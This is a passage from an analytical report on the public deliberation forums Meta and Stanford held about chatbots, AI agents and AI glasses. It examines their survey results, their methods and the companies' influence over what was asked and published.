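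These gains were real but started from a low base. After the event, fewer than half of the participants in every country could identify the accurate definition of how chatbots work, and in Brazil the share fell from 38.2 to 36.5 per cent. Only 21 per cent of Spanish participants and 24 per cent of American participants knew what kind of data large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from. On the questions with a single right answer, correct answers rose as "don't know" responses fell, which Chang and colleagues interpret as a sign that people were acquiring new knowledge and not necessarily giving up false beliefs. That fits the worry that people could remain confident in false beliefs when nobody in the discussion corrects them.

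The forum taught people something, but Chang and colleagues give no scores for the control group, so some of the improvement may come from taking the quiz twice or looking up the answers in between. They also don't test whether the people who learned most changed their opinions most, as Luskin and colleagues did for Manchester, so these figures don't connect the learning to the changes of opinion.

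Most of the average ratings did not change measurably more among participants than among controls. The lab counts these opinions as considered too, since participants still held them after hearing the arguments against them. But an unchanged rating doesn't show whether a participant weighed those arguments or ignored them. A stable average may also hide people moving in opposite directions, as it did on the death penalty in Manchester. If changed and unchanged ratings both count as considered, the ratings alone can't show whether anyone considered the arguments.

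### Did people change places?

Goyal and colleagues ask whether deliberation changed the order of participants from least to most supportive. They measure this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after deliberation. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla first rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If all three ratings go up by one point, every pair keeps its order and the correlation is 1. If only Ana's rating changes, from 2 to 6, she overtakes Ben but stays below Carla. Two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so the correlation is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. If every pair reversed, it would be −1.

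Across 44 opinion questions in the 2023 forum, the median correlation between the two surveys was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls. Participants had a lower correlation than controls on 41 questions, the same on two and a higher one on the remaining question. The results were similar in the 2022 metaverse forum, where the medians were 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, and participants had the lower correlation on 69 of 71 questions.

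The difference is very consistent but small. A correlation of 0.327 means that about 66 per cent of pairs kept their order, and 0.385 means that about 69 per cent did. Nearly a third of pairs switched among people who only answered the same questions twice. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened without deliberation, much as Converse's work on random answers would predict.

Goyal and colleagues also measured variance, or how widely opinions were spread. In 2023 it fell by a median of 9.3 per cent among participants and 5.8 per cent among controls, so participants' opinions ended up somewhat closer together. In 2022 it fell by less among participants than among controls, 4.0 against 6.8 per cent, and it rose on 28 of the 71 questions. The results from the two years don't support a general claim that deliberation brings people closer or drives them apart.

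The share of "no opinion" answers is a simpler measure and may be more telling. In 2023 it fell from 9.2 to 5.9 per cent among participants, but only from 8.3 to 8.2 per cent among controls. The forum helped some people form a view. The rank correlations leave these people out because they include only those who gave a number both times.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that reshuffled rankings may reflect real engagement with the arguments, since a group that merely drifts towards its average would keep its order. However, people's answers contain random error, which can change the order more easily as opinions converge. Two people at 3 and 8 will rarely swap places by accident, but they easily can once they have moved to 5 and 6. The greater convergence in 2023 could therefore have produced some of the extra reshuffling. Convergence can't explain all of it, because rankings also shifted more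 among participants than among controls in 2022, when participants' opinions converged less.

National differences may also have contributed, because Goyal and colleagues appear to rank people from all the countries in one list. When Spaniards became more favourable to humanlike chatbots and Germans less so, many Spaniards would have passed many Germans in that list, even if the order within each country had stayed the same.

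Participants may also have gone along with their group. Goyal and colleagues studied this in Shaping Our Future, a 2021 deliberative poll held with 38 American colleges and universities, in which 617 people met in 116 groups. The researchers used an AI model to rate each statement from 0 for opposing the proposal under discussion to 2 for supporting it. Where a group's average rating was one point higher, its opinion moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the 0 to 10 scale. Even members who said nothing about a proposal moved by 1.2 points. If each group moves its members' opinions in its own direction, rankings across the whole forum will change both when people weigh reasons and when they go along with their group.

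The link was stronger in groups whose members backed up their points with examples or anecdotes, which favours reasons as the explanation. New ideas made no detectable difference. But a vivid anecdote can persuade people without being good evidence, and this poll had no control group. Repeating the analysis for Meta's forums would require matching what people said about each proposal to the survey questions, which Goyal and colleagues had no clean way to do.

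## How the method changed in the forums on AI agents and wearables

Meta and Stanford ran three more deliberative polls on AI in the two years after the chatbot forum. Two were about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The third was about AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record what the wearer sees. All three kept Fishkin's basic sequence but used smaller samples.

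### AI agents in five countries

In October 2024, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should interact with users and how far they should act on their own initiative. Meta wanted to extend public input to the Global South, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. As in 2023, the organisers recruited each country's sample separately. Chang and colleagues report a control group of another 1,033 people.

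The samples averaged 177 people per country, less than half the 2023 average. Even with random selection, a percentage from a sample that size has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 5 in 2023.

CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants and controls had similar demographics and attitudes to AI. It does not name the people who vetted the briefing materials. The agenda had 19 proposals. Participants preferred that users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than having memory on by default or being asked only once. They were also more willing to accept an agent's help with a personal relationship if the other person knew about it.

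In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent between the two surveys. Some people apparently tried these tools for the first time around the forum, so their second answers may reflect that experience as well as the discussion. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 76.0 to 87.8 per cent in Turkey but only from 62.7 to 63.8 per cent in South Africa, according to figures the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published later. Neither publication compares these changes with the control group's answers, so the figures don't show how much of the rise the forum caused.

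### A forum shared by six companies

In November 2025, Stanford brought together Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere for a second forum on AI agents. The 503 participants came from India and the United States and met for two discussion sessions.

This time the lab named some of those who vetted the briefing materials, which is an improvement on 2023. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists academics from two Indian institutions, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which gathers public views on AI. Some of these reviewers also sat on the expert panels. But CIP was not fully independent of the organisers, because it had joined Stanford and the companies in convening the forum, as CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains.

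Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, though they were more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing from location or language. Neither the lab's announcement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives before-and-after percentages for these findings or mentions a control group, so it is unclear whether participants became cautious during the forum or already were.

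Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that more companies would join another industry-wide forum later in 2026. There is no sign yet that it has taken place. Meta's list of forums, updated on 5 June 2026, ends with those of November 2025, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* showed no 2026 forum as of May. Neither list is recent enough to rule out an autumn forum.

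### AI glasses

Meta's forum on wearables also met in November 2025, and the lab published the results in June 2026. The forum had 319 American and 261 Indian participants, though Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives a rounded total of 550. An advisory committee, again unnamed, vetted the materials and supplied many of the experts.

The organisers added a chatbot that answered participants' questions about the briefing materials before the event. About 85 per cent of the Indian participants used it, as did 57 per cent of the Americans. It probably helped people who found the materials difficult, but the lab doesn't report how accurate its answers were.

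The table shows the percentage in favour of some of the proposals before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone when to record | 18.2 → 16.0 | 52.5 → 39.4 |
| The user controls processing and directs all recording | 72.5 → 85.5 | 81.0 → 81.2 |
| People decide for themselves how to use glasses in public | 59.2 → 67.9 | 73.3 → 71.4 |
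| Governments decide how people use glasses in public | 31.6 → 38.9 | 64.9 → 74.1 |
| The AI assistant decides how people use glasses in public | 21.5 → 19.6 | 62.4 → 50.0 |
| Workplaces and schools decide the rules on their premises | 62.7 → 80.4 | 75.0 → 79.6 |

The text of the Indian report gives final support for glasses that make decisions on their own as 29.4 per cent, but the correct figure must be the 39.4 per cent in its table, which matches the 13.1-point fall listed beside it. In the United States, support for that proposal hardly changed, but opposition rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent as undecided people formed an opinion.

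After deliberation, at least half of the Indian participants supported letting individuals, governments, companies and the AI assistant each decide how people use the glasses in public. These answers are hard to combine into one policy. Some people may have wanted shared responsibility, but survey respondents also tend to agree with statements they are shown. In the same survey, 50.9 per cent of Indian participants agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, compared with 20 per cent of Americans. The tendency to agree could also explain part of that gap. But even if only half of the Indians who agreed meant it, about a quarter of the Indian participants doubted that the platform was neutral.

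The lab calls both samples representative. In the Indian sample, 62 per cent were men, 45 per cent had degrees and 63 per cent lived in urban areas, although most Indians live in rural areas. The reports don't show how many people the organisers invited, so nobody can calculate the dropout as they can for 2023.

A control group answered both surveys, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares it with the participants only before the event. The lab's reports don't give the control group's size or subtract its change from the participants' change. Chang and colleagues did subtract it for 2023, and most of the significant American changes were no longer significant. The changes in the table may therefore overstate the forum's effect.

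The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's press release, *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, reports that participants preferred wearables tailored to their culture and broadly supported AI agents that respond to emotional cues. The two country reports contain no results on these subjects, but both findings closely resemble those of the 2024 forum on agents.

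### Less time in the rooms

Gelauff and colleagues publish the platform's records for every forum. Dividing the total hours spent in the discussion rooms by the number of people assigned to them gives the average discussion time per person, excluding plenary sessions and reading at home.

| Forum | Hours scheduled | People assigned | Total hours spent | Average hours | Share of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
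| Metaverse, 2022 | 5 | 7,863 | 19,060 | 2.4 | 48% |
| Chatbots, 2023 | 3.8 | 1,602 | 3,243 | 2.0 | 53% |
| Agents, 2024 | 3 | 911 | 1,851 | 2.0 | 68% |
| Agents, 2025 | 2.5 | 535 | 903 | 1.7 | 68% |
| Wearables, 2025 | 5 | 600 | 1,018 | 1.7 | 34% |

Scheduled time halved between 2022 and the 2025 forum on agents, but the time participants spent fell by less because they attended a larger share of the shorter event.

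The five-hour length listed for the wearables forum looks doubtful. It would mean that participants missed two-thirds of the discussion, yet 580 of the 600 people assigned completed the forum and both surveys. The records list four sessions. If two were for Americans and two for Indians, each person was scheduled for 2.5 hours and attended 68 per cent of that time, as in the two forums on agents. This split is a guess, but it fits the numbers better than a sudden drop in attendance.

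The 2024 discussion was shorter than the 2023 one but allowed more time for each proposal. In 2023, groups had 3.8 hours for 38 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before subtracting the time for introductions and writing questions. In 2024, they had about nine and a half minutes for each of the 19 proposals. With turns of 45 seconds, a group of about ten had time for roughly twelve turns per proposal in 2024, compared with eight in 2023.

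Learning did not obviously suffer either. The share of Americans who could define a chatbot's hallucinations rose by 15.6 points in 2023 and by 16.6 points, from 38.4 to 55.0 per cent, in the wearables forum. But people can learn a definition from a booklet, whereas they need discussion to hear from someone in different circumstances and answer that person's objections. Participants in Manchester had about five and a half hours for this in their small groups. After 1.7 hours of discussion, the second survey is better evidence of what people think after reading a briefing and hearing some reactions to it than of what they would think after a long argument.

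Nobody has measured how much the lost time matters. The countries, topics and materials changed along with the schedule, so comparing the forums can't isolate the effect of having less time. The organisers could measure it by randomly assigning some groups twice as much time as others, which would cost little online.

### Who chose the questions and who paid

Meta chose the countries in 2023, and its generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford, according to Democracy Technologies. Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect a whole category of decisions. It also develops the educational materials with Stanford and outside experts. Stanford runs the discussions and publishes the results. More organizations shared control of the agenda in the 2025 forum on agents, but all six companies involved had a commercial interest in the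 answers.

Meta probably paid most of the forums' direct costs. Harris wrote that BIT would host the 2022 forum "on our behalf", and Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, describe Meta as one of four companies that commissioned such work. Neither Meta's Transparency Center pages on the forums nor Stanford's announcements give a budget. Grants from the US National Science Foundation also partly supported the platform.

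In April 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that Meta was supporting a consortium of independent researchers to evaluate data from the forums. Meta's AI experts had also begun working with the lab on ways to use AI in the forums, including in the exchanges between participants and experts. This may well improve the research and the software, but it also means that Meta, the forums' sponsor, helps shape the tools and supports some of the people who assess the results.

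### What Meta did with the results

Meta's clearest example comes from the 2022 metaverse forum, which it says played "a direct role" in adding mute assist, an automatic speech detection tool, to its Horizon virtual worlds. Meta doesn't explain which finding led to the feature or what it would have done without the forum.

When the 2023 results came out in April 2024, Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* only that the company's teams had been reviewing them to help plan future work. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, goes further and says the forum helped shape some of the company's most basic design choices. These include notifications that tell users what the AI is doing, the company's strategy on chatbot memory, and a decision to give AI agents a more neutral default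 style.

These claims are plausible, since participants did ask for transparency. But Meta gives no dates, internal documents or descriptions of the options it rejected, and a company might well add notifications without consulting anyone. On memory, Meta cites an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. The version that drew 78 to 88 per cent support also let users see and delete their history. Meta omits this condition from its account of the memory decision.

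Meta names no product or policy change resulting from the later forums. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the results as broad support for personalised AI and connects them with the company's plans for "personal superintelligence". On wearables, Meta says its product teams receive briefings. The lab promised in 2025 that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results. More than a year later, no independently documented change to Meta's AI products or policies can be traced to any of these forums.

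### The case against company-run consultation

Critics object most to Meta's power over the agenda. Canning Malkin, who researches agenda-setting in citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments limit what a deliberation can achieve before anyone selects the participants or experts. A company can do the same. It can ask only questions whose answers it could accept, then adopt the recommendations that suit its plans and drop the rest. It still gains a reputation for listening, and regulators may feel less need to act once the public appears to have been consulted. Users also can't punish Meta for ignoring a forum the way voters can punish a government that ignores a citizens' assembly.

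The forums provide some support for this argument. In the wearables forum, participants rated proposals about who should control the glasses and who should make the rules, but the published list contains no proposal to keep always-on glasses off the market. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* lists better "product market fit" and greater legitimacy with users among the benefits for the companies. In all 11 national samples from 2023 to 2025, participants were more positive about AI's impact on their lives after the forum than before it, by 1.1 to 11.8 points. This shift could come from learning about a useful technology or from materials that a technology company helped to write.

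Still, not all the results favoured Meta. Indian participants' support for glasses that record unprompted fell sharply, and participants in several forums asked for controls that could make a product less convenient or limit the data it collects. Because Meta publishes such findings, outsiders can criticise it for ignoring them. In Meta's defence, Broxmeyer argues that open publication lets other companies, researchers and governments use the results.

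Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" and that products could only benefit from a more diverse set of views. Rose also accepted it was fair to ask whether Meta would use the results. Meta explains the lack of visible changes by saying that it designs the forums around lasting principles, which influence many decisions over a long period. That is a sensible way to consult people about fast-changing technology, but it makes the forums' influence almost impossible to check.

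In *Let the Public Govern AI*, a defence of deliberation from Stanford, Siu (2025) argues that it brings up questions a company's internal teams miss. But Siu opens with news reports, from nearly two years after the chatbot forum, about Meta's internal AI guidelines, as a reminder that a small group of people often decides such rules behind closed doors. Siu concedes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for companies to deliberate with the public.

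Siu is right that goodwill is a weak guarantee. Meta could take a more modest step and promise before each forum begins that it will respond specifically, as Democracy Technologies suggests. For every proposal, it could state whether it will follow the participants' view and why. The company would still make the final decision, but the public could see when it had refused. Meta has not published such a response for any of its forums on AI.
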